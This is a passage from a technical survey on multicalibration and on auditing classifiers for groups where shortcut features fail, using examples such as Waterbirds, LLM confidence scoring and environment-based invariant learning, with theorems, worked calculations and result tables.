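Because the cells do not overlap, the second step gives a predictor that is calibrated on all of them, up to sampling error. Its predictions will also be close to the true probabilities if those probabilities vary little within each cell.

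Write p\*(x) for the true probability given the whole input. The theorem assumes that there is some ideal representation h from which a smooth function w gives the true probability, so that p\*(x) = w(h(x)). Smooth means that |w(h) − w(h′)| is at most L‖h − h′‖<sup>β</sup>, where β is between 0 and 1. The representation in use must be close to the ideal one. With enough data, Theorem 7 then states that any predictor p̂ that is multicalibrated on the cells satisfies

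$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(X)-p^*(X))^2\big]\;\lesssim\;L^2\left(\frac{r^{\beta}}{B^{2\beta}}+e_h^{\beta}\right)+\alpha_n^2 ,$$

where the symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The terms are as follows.

- L<sup>2</sup> measures how sharply the true probability can change as the representation changes.
- r<sup>β</sup>/B<sup>2β</sup> comes from the width of the cells. A cell with sides of about 1/B in r dimensions is about √r/B across, and finer cuts make it smaller.
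- e<sub>h</sub> is the mean squared distance between the representation in use and the ideal one. Finer cells and more labels do not reduce it if the representation stays the same.
- α<sub>n</sub> is the calibration error that remains within the cells when there are n labelled cases.

Finer cells also contain fewer cases each. For the simple method in step 2, this adds an error of about B<sup>r</sup>/n, so the method suits representations with only a few numbers. The Waterbirds layer described earlier has 100,352 numbers per image, so splitting each number's range in two would create 2<sup>100,352</sup> cells for 4,795 images.

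Small failure groups make this harder. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.17% of the Waterbirds training set, so isolating them with equal-sized cells would take at least 86 cells. With four numbers per image, B would have to be 4, giving 256 cells. If half the images were used to make the cells, each cell would have only about nine images left for estimating the probabilities.

### Cells that contain only the shortcut

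If the representation contains only the shortcut, e<sub>h</sub> cannot shrink to zero. In the toy example, suppose ĥ = S. The true probability given the whole input is C, so the natural ideal representation is h = C, with L = β = 1. S differs from C in 5% of cases, so e<sub>h</sub> is 0.05 regardless of the amount of data. (The theorem also assumes that each number varies continuously, but adding a little noise to S would fix that.)

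Choosing another h does not help. Because p\* jumps from 0 to 1, smoothness requires cases with C = 0 and C = 1 to be at least L<sup>−1/β</sup> apart in h. But S gives the same value to a 95%/5% mixture of the two, so the mean squared distance between S and h is at least 0.95 × 0.05 × L<sup>−2/β</sup>. Substituting this into the bound makes the term L<sup>2</sup>e<sub>h</sub><sup>β</sup> at least 0.0475<sup>β</sup>, which is never below 0.0475.

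The method's actual error is also 0.0475, because averaging within the cells S = 0 and S = 1 reproduces the original shortcut-only predictor. In their strongest results, Burhanpurkar and colleagues assume that e<sub>h</sub> goes to zero as the training data grow. They call this the Learnability Assumption, and a representation that contains only the shortcut violates it.

The bound also extends to a true probability that no smooth function of h matches exactly, with an added term ε², where ε is the largest mismatch on any input. This doesn't help with the shortcut-only representation, because when S = 1, any single prediction is at least 0.5 away from the truth for either C = 0 or C = 1, so ε² is at least 0.25.

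Burhanpurkar and colleagues state that it is generally impossible to ensure that any method of this kind succeeds, or to detect whether it has. The two worlds described earlier, in which C does or does not determine the label, show why. An analyst who sees only S and the labels gets the same cells and predictions in both worlds, although only one has a failure group.

The method has a weaker guarantee that holds even if the representation is far from ideal. If the original classifier's final layers are smooth, replacing its output with the cell averages does not increase the mean squared distance from the true probabilities, apart from terms that shrink with suitable cells and more data. The guarantee covers only the population average, so predictions for a small group could still get worse.

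Burhanpurkar and colleagues construct true probabilities that no network of a certain form can approximate, but that their method can recover from the early layers of such a network. This is encouraging for auditors because it shows that a layer can support better predictions than the network's own output, even when no retraining of the same network would make that output approximate the true probabilities.

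The researchers used handwritten digits from MNIST with artificial labels. They set each image's true probability to its digit divided by ten, so an image of a 7 had a 70% chance of a positive label. They trained a network on the resulting yes-or-no labels, then divided each number in its four-number layer into B intervals, which gave B⁴ cells. With B between 2 and 6, the cells gave predictions closer to the true probabilities than the network's own. At B = 9, there were 6,561 cells with fewer than eight training images each, and the method overfitted.

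The experimenters had set the probabilities, so they could measure success directly, which is rarely possible with real data. But the digit was the only feature that predicted the label, so the network had no shortcut to learn. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when training favours a shortcut.

### Groups made from embeddings

Researchers have also formed multicalibration groups from embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text or an image. Much of this work concerns the confidence of language models, because questions to a chatbot do not come with recorded attributes such as age or sex. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) forms groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts and by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. It then corrects a score that estimates how likely an answer is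 to be right, until the score is calibrated on all of these groups.

Detommaso and colleagues report better calibration and accuracy than existing methods across several models and question sets. But the embedding determines the clusters, so calibration on them doesn't show whether the embedding omits something important. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) also calibrates confidence within groups of question-answer pairs, and its guarantee depends on how the user divides them.

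*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing for omitted groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata studied Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They began with topic groups, some based on embeddings of the question, and then added groups based on the written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or considers several plausible answers. Another language model read the reasoning and assigned the groups.

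In one example, some answers to held-out questions about computer security had confidence scores between 70% and 80% after calibration by topic. Their average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of them were correct, so the scores looked well calibrated. The percentages are consistent with 87 answers, which divide as follows.

| Reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
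| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |

Within this set, the first group's share times its average error is about −0.10, and the second group's is about +0.09. These products nearly cancel, as the errors do within a level set of the shortcut-only predictor. The two groups can be separated by the written reasoning but not by the topic.

Fedorova and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so its size may not be typical. They found a smaller but consistent gain on four sets of questions. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on held-out data.

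| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. On three of the four sets, reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone. However, Fedorova and colleagues give an example in which adding a group makes the correction loop take different steps and end with a worse predictor.

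The gain came from a new source of information, not from a more powerful auditor using the old one. An embedding of the question cannot contain reasoning the model has not yet written, so this case differs from one in which a network receives the causal feature and then discards it. The topic groups are coarser than the embeddings behind them, so a more flexible auditor using the full embedding might have predicted some of the same errors. The experiment did not involve a known shortcut, so the groups it revealed may not be ones on which a shortcut fails.

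Ye and Li ran a more controlled test on ordinary data columns. They removed the categorical features and gave the auditors no division into groups. Even flexible decision trees then failed to correct group-specific errors, because they could split the data only on the remaining columns. The covariance argument predicts this failure when those columns contain too little information about the groups.

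Other recent tests take their groups from recorded attributes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses CelebA, where the task is to detect blond hair, and CivilComments. Its CelebA groups are based on labels for sex, age, hair, skin and other facial features, and its CivilComments groups on which identities a comment mentions. These attributes include the usual shortcuts in both datasets, but a group such as "men" is defined by the shortcut's value, not by whether the shortcut fails. Most men in CelebA do not have blond hair, so a predictor can be calibrated for men, overall and within each level set, while giving blond men the same low probability as other men.

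## If a small auditor could find the group, why do training and auditing miss it?

Training ought to remove any error that a small auditor could find, because adding the auditor to the network would lower the network's loss. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for most sizes of network. But the proof assumes that the network comes close to the lowest loss it could achieve on the whole population, and training on a few thousand images doesn't ensure that. An audit of the finished network has the same shortage of data, and some kinds of group are also computationally hard to find.

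### Adding the auditor to the network

Take a predictor f and an auditor c with values between −1 and 1, and write β for the violation that c finds. Adding βc to the prediction changes the mean squared error L to

$$L(f+\beta c)=L(f)-2\beta^2+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]\;\le\;L(f)-\beta^2 .$$

Clipping the corrected predictions to [0, 1] cannot increase the error. If f is a network with n nodes and c is a network with k nodes, then a network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute the corrected predictor, because clipping takes two nodes. So a violation of β means that a network with only k + 2 more nodes than f has a loss at least β² lower.

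This doesn't yet show that f is a poor choice among networks of its own size, because the larger network might do better than any network with n nodes. Błasiok and colleagues show that this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. The lowest achievable loss is at most 1 for the smallest networks, never rises as networks grow, and never falls below 0. If the size increases in steps of k + 2 nodes, at most 1/Δ of those steps can therefore lower the loss by more than a given amount Δ. The steps can start from k + 2 different sizes, so there are at most (k + 2)/Δ sizes at which adding k + 2 nodes lowers the loss by more than Δ.

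For all other sizes, the theorem shows that any network whose loss is within ε of the lowest for its size is multicalibrated over all k-node auditors, with a tolerance of √(Δ + ε). (Błasiok and colleagues write α instead of Δ.) The network doesn't need to be able to represent the true probabilities, and the result extends to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained on.

Błasiok and colleagues could not establish whether neural networks have that many exceptional sizes, but they found a simpler family of predictors that has nearly that many. Suppose the label is the majority result of 101 coin tosses, and a predictor's size is the number of tosses it reads. A predictor that reads 100 tosses or fewer, however well it uses them, has a violation of about 0.04 on an auditor that reads one of the remaining tosses. Every size from 0 to 100 is exceptional at any tolerance below that,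 because reading one more toss always helps.

Penalising network size removes the exceptions. If each node adds Δ/(k + 2) to the quantity being minimised, adding an auditor lowers that quantity whenever the auditor's squared violation exceeds Δ. The network that minimises it across all sizes therefore has no squared violation above Δ.

### What the theorem implies for 56 waterbirds

Suppose a network's average error on waterbirds on land is 0.9. These images make up 1.17% of the Waterbirds training set, so the violation is 0.0105 and the proof guarantees a loss reduction of about 0.0001. To rule out such a violation, Δ must be near 0.0001, which allows about 9,000(k + 2) exceptional sizes, or about nine million for an auditor with k = 1,000 nodes.

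Much of this weakness comes from the small correction in the proof, which raises the predictions for these birds by only 0.0105. Raising them by their full average error of 0.9 would lower the loss by 0.0117 × 0.81, or 0.0095. The same counting argument then gives far fewer exceptions, and fewer still for networks large enough to match the background-only predictor, whose mean squared error is only 0.044.

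| Correction | Loss available to lose | Guaranteed reduction | Exceptional sizes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the violation, as in the proof | 1 | 0.00011 | About 9,000(k + 2) |
| By the full average error | 1 | 0.0095 | About 106(k + 2) |
| By the full average error | 0.044 | 0.0095 | Fewer than 5(k + 2) |

The proof also works for auditors that read the network's own layers, in which case k counts only the nodes the auditor adds. An auditor that computes a linear function of the last layer adds one node, so k = 1.

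So the group's small size does not explain why shortcuts survive training. Cross-entropy makes the incentive to correct these errors even stronger, because it penalises confident errors heavily. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the images but account for 29% of the background-only predictor's loss.

The better explanation is that real training does not meet the theorem's conditions. Błasiok and colleagues stress that their result is about what networks can represent, not about particular training methods such as stochastic gradient descent. They call their assumption of unlimited data and computing power "highly unrealistic", and they warn against concluding that minimising loss automatically makes a model fair. Gradient descent also tends to learn some features before others, as the work on eigenfunctions found, so training may end with the loss well above its minimum.

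Experiments support the warning. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025) report in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* that ordinary loss minimisation often does not produce multicalibration. They tested linear models on census data, ResNets on photographs of faces and skin lesions, and the language model DistilBERT on online comments.

Their remedy fits an ensemble of small decision trees on the model's prediction and a list of known groups to reduce the squared error. They then replace the theorem's assumption with a testable one. If fitting a second ensemble would lower the loss by at most ε, the multicalibration error is at most √ε, plus an allowance for rounding. In their data, the second fit barely lowered the loss. But this test covers only the listed groups, and nobody would have listed the group on which an unknown shortcut fails.

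### Memorised failures

A network with millions of parameters can fit the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land without learning what a waterbird looks like. Suppose it gives every training image a probability of 0.99 for the correct label, but does so for these 56 by memorizing details peculiar to each photograph. Its violation on them is then 0.0117 × 0.01, or about 0.0001. On new photographs of waterbirds on land, its average error might be 0.4, which is a violation of 0.0047.

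No auditor can find the failure on the training images, even with a list of the waterbirds on land. If an auditor's values lie between −1 and 1, the violation it finds cannot be larger than the average absolute error, which is 0.01 here.

Linear auditors on the last layer can miss the problem even when the network has memorised nothing. If training has brought the last layer's weights to the minimum of the cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. For the weight on feature φ<sub>j</sub>, this means that

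$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\phi_j(x)\,(f(x)-y)\big]=0 ,$$

which is exactly the condition for passing an audit with φ<sub>j</sub>. Błasiok and colleagues credit Kim and colleagues with this observation about retrained last layers. In the face experiment, by contrast, the auditors worked on photographs from other collections, so they still had errors to find.

Błasiok and colleagues note that if the training set is large enough relative to the number of parameters, minimising the training loss also nearly minimises the population loss, so their theorem applies. They find this argument unsatisfactory because the known bounds are too loose to describe real networks. They think the theorem is more relevant to training that passes through the data once, as is common for large language models, because each example is then new and memorising it doesn't help with the next.

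A single pass does not solve the problem on Waterbirds, though. Sagawa and colleagues' network still misclassified almost all of its worst group after one pass. It had not had time to memorise much, but its loss was also far from the lowest.

### Searching held-out data

The violation is visible again on held-out images, but a search over many auditors also finds violations that are due to chance. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set is 959 images. With that many held-out images and a predictor whose mean squared error is 0.044, an auditor that assigns +1 or −1 at random has a violation with a standard deviation of √(0.044/959), or 0.0068. About one in eight of these random auditors would therefore show a violation of at least 0.0105, the size of the real one.

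Ye and Li divide each violation by the auditor's root mean square, which makes large and small groups comparable. For the waterbirds on land this gives 0.0105/√0.0117, or about 0.097, while a random auditor still gets about 0.007. The group would stand out clearly if the search tried it.

The difficulty is having enough data to search a large class reliably. In Ye and Li's analysis, the number of cases sufficient for this grows as V/α², where V measures how flexible the auditors are and is roughly the number of features for a linear auditor. For the 100,352 features of the Waterbirds layer and α = 0.097, V/α² is about 10.6 million, before any constant factors. The 959 images are far fewer than that, but this is a worst-case figure, and an auditor with a strong penalty on large weights may need far fewer cases.

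*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that some of this need for data is unavoidable. It measures a group's error by adding up violations over level sets. To get the worst group's total below ε, any method needs about 1/ε² cases for overall calibration or for a fixed number of groups. If the number of groups may grow even slowly as ε shrinks, any method needs about 1/ε³ cases in the worst case. For ε = 0.0105, these are roughly 9,000 and 860,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. The hard examples in the proof are simple, with a single input and an outcome that becomes steadily more likely as the input rises. However, this worst-case result doesn't show that Waterbirds needs that many cases.

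The correction loop can overfit too. Ye and Li found in simulations that running it too long raised prediction error, and *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* also reports that analysts need to stop early, using held-out data to decide when. An analyst who stops early to avoid fitting noise may stop before the loop reaches a small group.

### When the search itself is hard

Even with unlimited data, an auditor would have to find the violated group among all the candidates. Checking them one at a time works for a short list, but 40 yes-or-no attributes define about a trillion combinations. Kearns and colleagues point out that the data needed to estimate all of them, by contrast, grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

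Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that problem, some function in a class predicts a set of labels slightly better than chance, and the learner must find any function that also beats chance, perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means the labels need not come from a function in the class.

One direction of the proof is the correction loop. Within a level set, the errors serve as labels, and a violated group is a function that correlates with them. A weak learner then returns a function that also correlates with the errors, which is enough for a correction even if that function is not one of the original groups.

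A short calculation shows the idea behind the other direction. Suppose half of the labels are positive and some auditor c has a correlation E[c(y − ½)] = ρ with them. If f is multicalibrated with tolerance α, then E[c(f − ½)] is at least ρ − α, so f cannot be ½ everywhere. If f is also exactly calibrated overall, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac12)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\tfrac12)^2\big]\ge(\rho-\alpha)^2 .$$

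The multicalibrated predictor therefore does better than chance itself, so producing it solves the learning problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of multicalibration must grow as a power of the number of groups for some classes.

Kearns and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for audits that compare acceptance rates or false-positive rates between groups. These audits are intractable in the worst case, even for simple classes of groups such as combinations of attributes or halfspaces (all the cases on one side of a flat boundary). But the equivalence holds for each data distribution, so a learning method that works well on a particular dataset can also audit it.

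Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, study whether acceptance rates are easier to audit when the features follow a Gaussian distribution. If each group is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, their algorithm can audit to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. If the boundary may lie anywhere, they prove under a cryptographic assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a useful guarantee, even for detecting whether a harmed group exists.

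A halfspace through the centre of Gaussian data contains half the population, so the positive result does not directly cover a failure group of 1% or 5%. It could still help when a larger group has a violation, as all the waterbirds together do in the toy example. Network representations may not be Gaussian, but Hsu and colleagues cite recent tests for the properties such algorithms rely on. They also note that the linear regressions used in earlier audits are not guaranteed to find the worst halfspace, so failing to find such a group doesn't prove that none exists.

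These hardness results probably don't explain why an audit of the last layer would miss the waterbirds. Once the cases are split by level set, a linear function can pick up the failures, and finding the one that best fits the errors only requires solving a system of linear equations, which is fast. The audit is more likely to miss them because it has too little data. Computation becomes a concern when identifying the group requires a more complicated function of the representation.

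### The class searched and the class guaranteed

Reports of a multicalibrated predictor usually name a class of groups, but the search may have covered that class poorly. In the limit of infinitely many correction rounds, Ye and Li's predictor is calibrated on a larger class than the auditor searches in each round. The larger class contains all sums of functions from the searched class and the limits of those sums.

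How much repeating the correction helps depends on the type of auditor. A sum of linear functions of a fixed representation is still linear, so repetition adds nothing with linear auditors unless they also use the predictions. Repetition can help with small trees, because a sum of many trees can fit patterns that no single one can.

Actual runs stop after finitely many rounds, when the worst normalised violation that the auditor finds falls below a threshold α. For any function h in the larger class, Ye and Li prove that, with enough data,

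$$\big|\mathbb{E}[h\,(y-f)]\big|\le\frac{2\alpha}{\kappa}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h^2]} .$$

Here κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the quality of the search. In every round, the auditor finds a function whose normalised correlation with the errors is at least κ times the best in the class. For a group with share γ, the bound on the average error is 2α/(κ√γ). With α = 0.01 and a perfect search (κ = 1), the average error for waterbirds on land would be at most 0.19. With κ = 0.1, the bound would be 1.85, which is too large to guarantee anything.

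An analyst cannot calculate κ from the audit, because that would require knowing the best function, which the search is trying to find. The classifier that accepts only black men and white women shows how small κ can get. A decision tree with two levels can represent black women as a group. But the usual procedure for growing a tree starts with the split that most reduces the error, and here splitting on race or sex alone does not reduce it. The audit may therefore stop before making any split and report success, even though a two-level tree would reveal an obvious violation. An audit can miss a failure group in the same way if a level set mixes images with both backgrounds.

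### How far a passing predictor can be from a multicalibrated one

*Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor with tiny violations can need more than tiny changes to become perfectly multicalibrated. The paper defines the distance to multicalibration as the average change in predictions needed to reach the nearest perfectly multicalibrated predictor.

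Their example has three equally common types of case and two overlapping groups, A and B. The predictor outputs 0.5 for everyone.

| Type | Groups | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A and B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.803 | 0.5 |

The average true probability is 0.5 in group A and 0.5015 in group B, so the only violation is 0.001. But the nearest perfectly multicalibrated predictor is 0.3 away. To be calibrated on A, a predictor must output either 0.5 for both types in A or their true probabilities. To be calibrated on B, it must output either 0.5015 for both types in B or their true probabilities. Type 2 belongs to both groups and can have only one prediction, so the true probabilities are the only solution.

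If the last probability were exactly 0.8, the original predictor would be perfectly multicalibrated, so the distance would be zero. The two situations can be arbitrarily close, so no fixed number of cases is enough to distinguish a distance of 0 from one of 0.3. Derhake and colleagues conclude that this distance cannot be audited.

They then smooth the distance so that tiny changes in the true probabilities no longer make it jump. The smoothed distance equals the distance to multicalibration over the original groups and all of their intersections. In the example, type 2 is the intersection of A and B, and the predictor is 0.3 too high there. Waterbirds on land are also an intersection, of waterbirds and images with a land background, so the smoothed distance accounts for errors on the group where the shortcut fails.

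The drawback is that k groups can divide the population into about 2<sup>k</sup> cells. Derhake and colleagues construct an example with one cell for each input and a predictor that always outputs 0.5. Either every outcome is a fair coin toss, or half of the inputs are always positive and the other half always negative. The smoothed distance is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. With 41 groups there are about a trillion inputs, and an auditor with 100,000 labelled samples would have a 0.5% chance of seeing any input twice. Without repeats, the two cases look almost identical to the auditor.

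In the toy example, an auditor could not tell a similar pair of worlds apart because the data left out the causal feature. Here the input leaves nothing out, and the only obstacle is that the auditor has too few cases. However, the construction relies on an arbitrary pattern of positive and negative inputs, and Derhake and colleagues suggest that simpler patterns might be auditable. A failure group that a small auditor could compute would be one of the simpler patterns.

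They also prove that auditing the smoothed distance is feasible when there are few cells and none is too rare. Waterbirds has only four cells, one for each combination of bird and background. But their method requires a record of which cell each case belongs to, and the auditor of an unknown shortcut doesn't have one.

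## Would outcomes, environment labels or inferred groups reveal the missing feature?

In the toy example, an auditor that receives outcomes as well as inputs can identify the failure group exactly. The label Y equals the causal feature C, so the cases with S = 1 and C = 0 are those with S = 1 and Y = 0. But no predictor that uses only S could pass this audit, because it must give every case with S = 1 the same prediction, while the audit requires 0 when Y = 0 and 1 when Y = 1. Kearns and colleagues pointed out that an unrestricted auditor of this kind can find fault with any imperfect predictor.

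Outcomes therefore help only if something limits how the auditor may use them. Records of each case's environment, such as a hospital or a region, can provide that limit, because a shortcut's strength often varies between environments while the effect of the causal feature does not. Without such records, the auditor can use one of several methods to try to infer environments or groups from the data.

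### An auditor that sees the outcome

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, extend multicalibration to auditors of the form h(x, y), which they call joint grouping functions. A predictor f passes exactly if, for every such auditor,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X,Y)\,(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v\big]=0\quad\text{at every prediction } v .$$

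The approximate version squares this quantity, averages it over the predictions and requires the result to be at most α.

In their main example, X₁ is a cause of the outcome and X₂ is an effect of it:

$$Y=X_1+\varepsilon_1,\qquad X_2=Y+\varepsilon_2 .$$

Here X₂ is the shortcut. Suppose X₁ and the noise terms ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances 1, 1 and 0.25. The best predictor from both features is f = 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.2. The predictor g = X₁, which uses only the cause, has an error of 1.

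Auditors that use only X₁ and X₂ find nothing wrong with f, because f is the true average of Y given both. Wu and colleagues add the auditor h = Y − X₂, which equals −ε₂. With σ₁² and σ₂² for the two noise variances, its average product with the error of f is

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,(Y-f)]=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}=0.2 ,$$

so f fails. The error of g is ε₁, which is unrelated to ε₂ at every value of X₁, so g passes. The audit rejects the more accurate predictor, which is the right choice if the shortcut is going to break. If X₂ stopped following Y but kept the same spread, the error of f would rise from 0.2 to 3.08, while that of g would stay at 1.

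Whoever chose h = Y − X₂ had to know that X₂ was an effect of the outcome. A careless choice can make the test impossible to pass. Take h(x, y) = y, and suppose that f is calibrated, so that the average of Y among cases with prediction v is v. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(Y-v)\mid f=v]=\mathbb{E}[Y^2\mid f=v]-v^2=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid f=v).$$

This is zero only if the prediction determines the outcome. When outcomes are noisy, no predictor passes, not even one that uses the causal feature perfectly.

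### Environments as auditors

Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by building their auditors from density ratios. For an environment e, the auditor is

$$h_e(x,y)=\frac{p_e(x,y)}{p_S(x,y)} ,$$

which compares how common a case is in that environment with how common it is in the pooled source data. It also equals P(e | x, y)/P(e), so an analyst can estimate it by training a classifier to guess the environment from the input and the outcome. A short calculation shows what these auditors test:

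$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[h_e\,(Y-v)\mid f=v\big]=\frac{p_e(v)}{p_S(v)}\;\mathbb{E}_e\big[Y-v\mid f=v\big].$$

The fraction on the right is how much more often the prediction v occurs in environment e than in the pooled data, and the last term is the average error there. Passing for every environment therefore means that the predictor is calibrated in every environment.

The auditor Y − X₂ from the example has this form. If X₂ were higher by a small amount δ in one environment, that environment's density ratio would be about 1 + δ(X₂ − Y)/σ₂².

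Invariant learning has the same aim. It seeks a representation Φ for which one function of Φ is the best predictor in every environment. Wu and colleagues prove that the two goals are equivalent up to a change of tolerance. If a one-to-one function of Φ passes the audit at α, no other function of Φ could lower the mean squared error in any environment by more than 2√α. Conversely, if no other function of Φ could lower the error in any environment by more than α, the predictor passes at √α/D, where D is the smallest environment's share of the data. They credit Wald and colleagues with the earlier link between exact invariance and calibration in each environment.

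They also show that the largest class of auditors a calibrated predictor can pass consists of weighted sums of such density ratios, taken from all distributions where no relabelling of its predictions would reduce the error. So choosing the auditors means choosing which changes the predictor has to handle. If only the mix of inputs changes, as in Ye and Li's covariate-shift theorem, the density ratio depends on x alone and ordinary auditors are enough.

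In the toy example, suppose that the data come equally from two environments, and that S agrees with C 99% of the time in the first and 91% in the second. The shortcut-only predictor gives 0.95 to every case with S = 1, but the true rates are 0.99 and 0.91. Auditors using S alone found no violation, but an auditor that also uses the environment label can select the cases with S = 1 in the first environment and find a violation of 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, which shows that the shortcut is unreliable.

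It has not supplied the causal feature, though. If the representation contains only S, the only prediction calibrated in both environments is 0.5 for everyone, which removes the confident errors but also all useful information.

The environment label helps more when the representation contains evidence about C that a predictor can pass ordinary auditing without fully using. The earlier predictor built on S and the 90% reliable readout D was multicalibrated but misclassified the whole failure group. Requiring calibration in each environment rules it out. A predictor that uses only D and outputs 0.9 or 0.1 is calibrated in both environments and classifies 90% of the failure group correctly, though it is less accurate on source data.

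### Groups that guide training but not prediction

When a predictor fails an auditor's test, the usual correction loop adds that auditor to the predictor. This is impossible if the auditor is a function of the outcome, because the outcome of a new case is unknown. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, uses the groups only during training.

1. Round the predictions so that they form level sets.
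2. Within each level set, fit the outcomes with a weighted sum of joint grouping functions. The fitted values, called pseudolabels, depend on both x and y.
3. Train the model again to predict the pseudolabels from x alone.
4. Repeat until the improvement that step 2 makes over the current predictions stops shrinking.

In the example with X₁ and X₂, their weights start at 0.2 and 0.8. Auditing with Y − X₂ and a constant changes them to about 0.40 and 0.70 after one round and about 0.57 and 0.60 after two. For Gaussian data like these, Wu and colleagues prove that the predictor converges to the best one that uses only the cause, so the weights tend to 1 and 0.

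Step 3 fails if the representation has lost the causal feature. The pseudolabels may differ between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background, but a model that receives only the background can learn only their average. The groups also cannot serve as a warning for a new photograph, because checking whether S = 1 and Y = 0 requires the label that the model is supposed to predict.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on three regression tasks. In their version of ACSIncome, the model predicts income itself and the environments are occupations with similar average incomes. In PovertyMap, it predicts a poverty index from satellite images, the environments are urban and rural areas, and the test images come from other countries. In VesselPower, it predicts a ship's power consumption from navigation and weather data, and there are no environment labels. They chose the training settings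 for all three tasks without target data. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model on data from the target distribution.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | MC-Pseudolabel | Trained on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, root mean squared error | 0.487 | 0.428 | 0.332 |
| PovertyMap, correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| VesselPower, root mean squared error | 1.92 | 1.61 | 1.18 |

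MC-Pseudolabel closed about two fifths of the gap to the oracle on ACSIncome and VesselPower, and about a tenth on PovertyMap. The PovertyMap gain of 0.02 is well within the reported uncertainty of 0.06, and the uncertainties on VesselPower are also large, at 0.23 and 0.20. Still, all nine competing methods that used PovertyMap's environment labels did worse than ordinary training. None of the three tasks has a known shortcut, so we cannot tell from these results whether the algorithm found a missing causal feature. Part of the oracle's lead may also come from correlations that hold only in the target data.

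### How much the environments must differ

Environment labels don't help if the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* for a linear model with Gaussian noise. The outcome Y depends on the causal features, and the shortcut features in environment e equal μ<sub>e</sub>Y plus noise, where μ<sub>e</sub> contains one number per shortcut feature. If μ<sub>e</sub> is the same in all environments, no amount of data identifies the causal features.

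With several shortcut features, each combination of them must change between at least two environments. Apart from rare exact cancellations, this holds if the differences between the μ<sub>e</sub> cover every shortcut direction, which takes at least one more environment than there are directions. A single shortcut needs two environments, but if nearly all of the 100,352 numbers in the Waterbirds layer could act as separate shortcuts, the condition would require about 100,000. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can be enough when the shortcuts have a simpler structure.

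*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives similar conditions for choosing variables in a regression. Leaving out a true predictor must break the invariance, adding a spurious one must introduce an association that varies between environments, and spurious variables must not exactly make up for a missing true one.

Diversity also affects how much data an analyst needs. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the number of cases required per environment grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how far the shortcuts' behaviour differs between environments, so halving γ quadruples the number of cases. In simulations where a method had to find four causal features among 20, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share it found from 0.20, the same as random guessing, to 1.00.

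Their Waterbirds results provide weaker support. Worst-group accuracy for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a standard method of invariant learning, was 74% in a "low diversity" version of the dataset and 86% in a "high diversity" version. But ordinary training improved by more, from 68% to 84%. The two versions differed in how strongly the background correlated with the type of bird, so most of the gain probably came from weakening the shortcut.

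Zhou and colleagues also prove that computation can be an obstacle even when the environments are informative. Assuming that certain hidden sparse patterns are computationally hard to find, they construct cases in which an exhaustive search can identify the causal direction from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can.

### Why mixed data cannot separate cause from shortcut

Many datasets pool cases from different environments without recording which environment each case came from. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, show that the environments may then be impossible to recover. They study classifiers for graphs, such as molecules, where one part of each graph determines the class and another part is a shortcut.

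Positive and negative labels are equally common. The causal part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments. The shortcut disagrees 10% of the time in the first environment and 30% in the second. The table gives the share of each type of case when the two environments are mixed equally.

| Which parts agree with the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
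| Both | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Only the causal part | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
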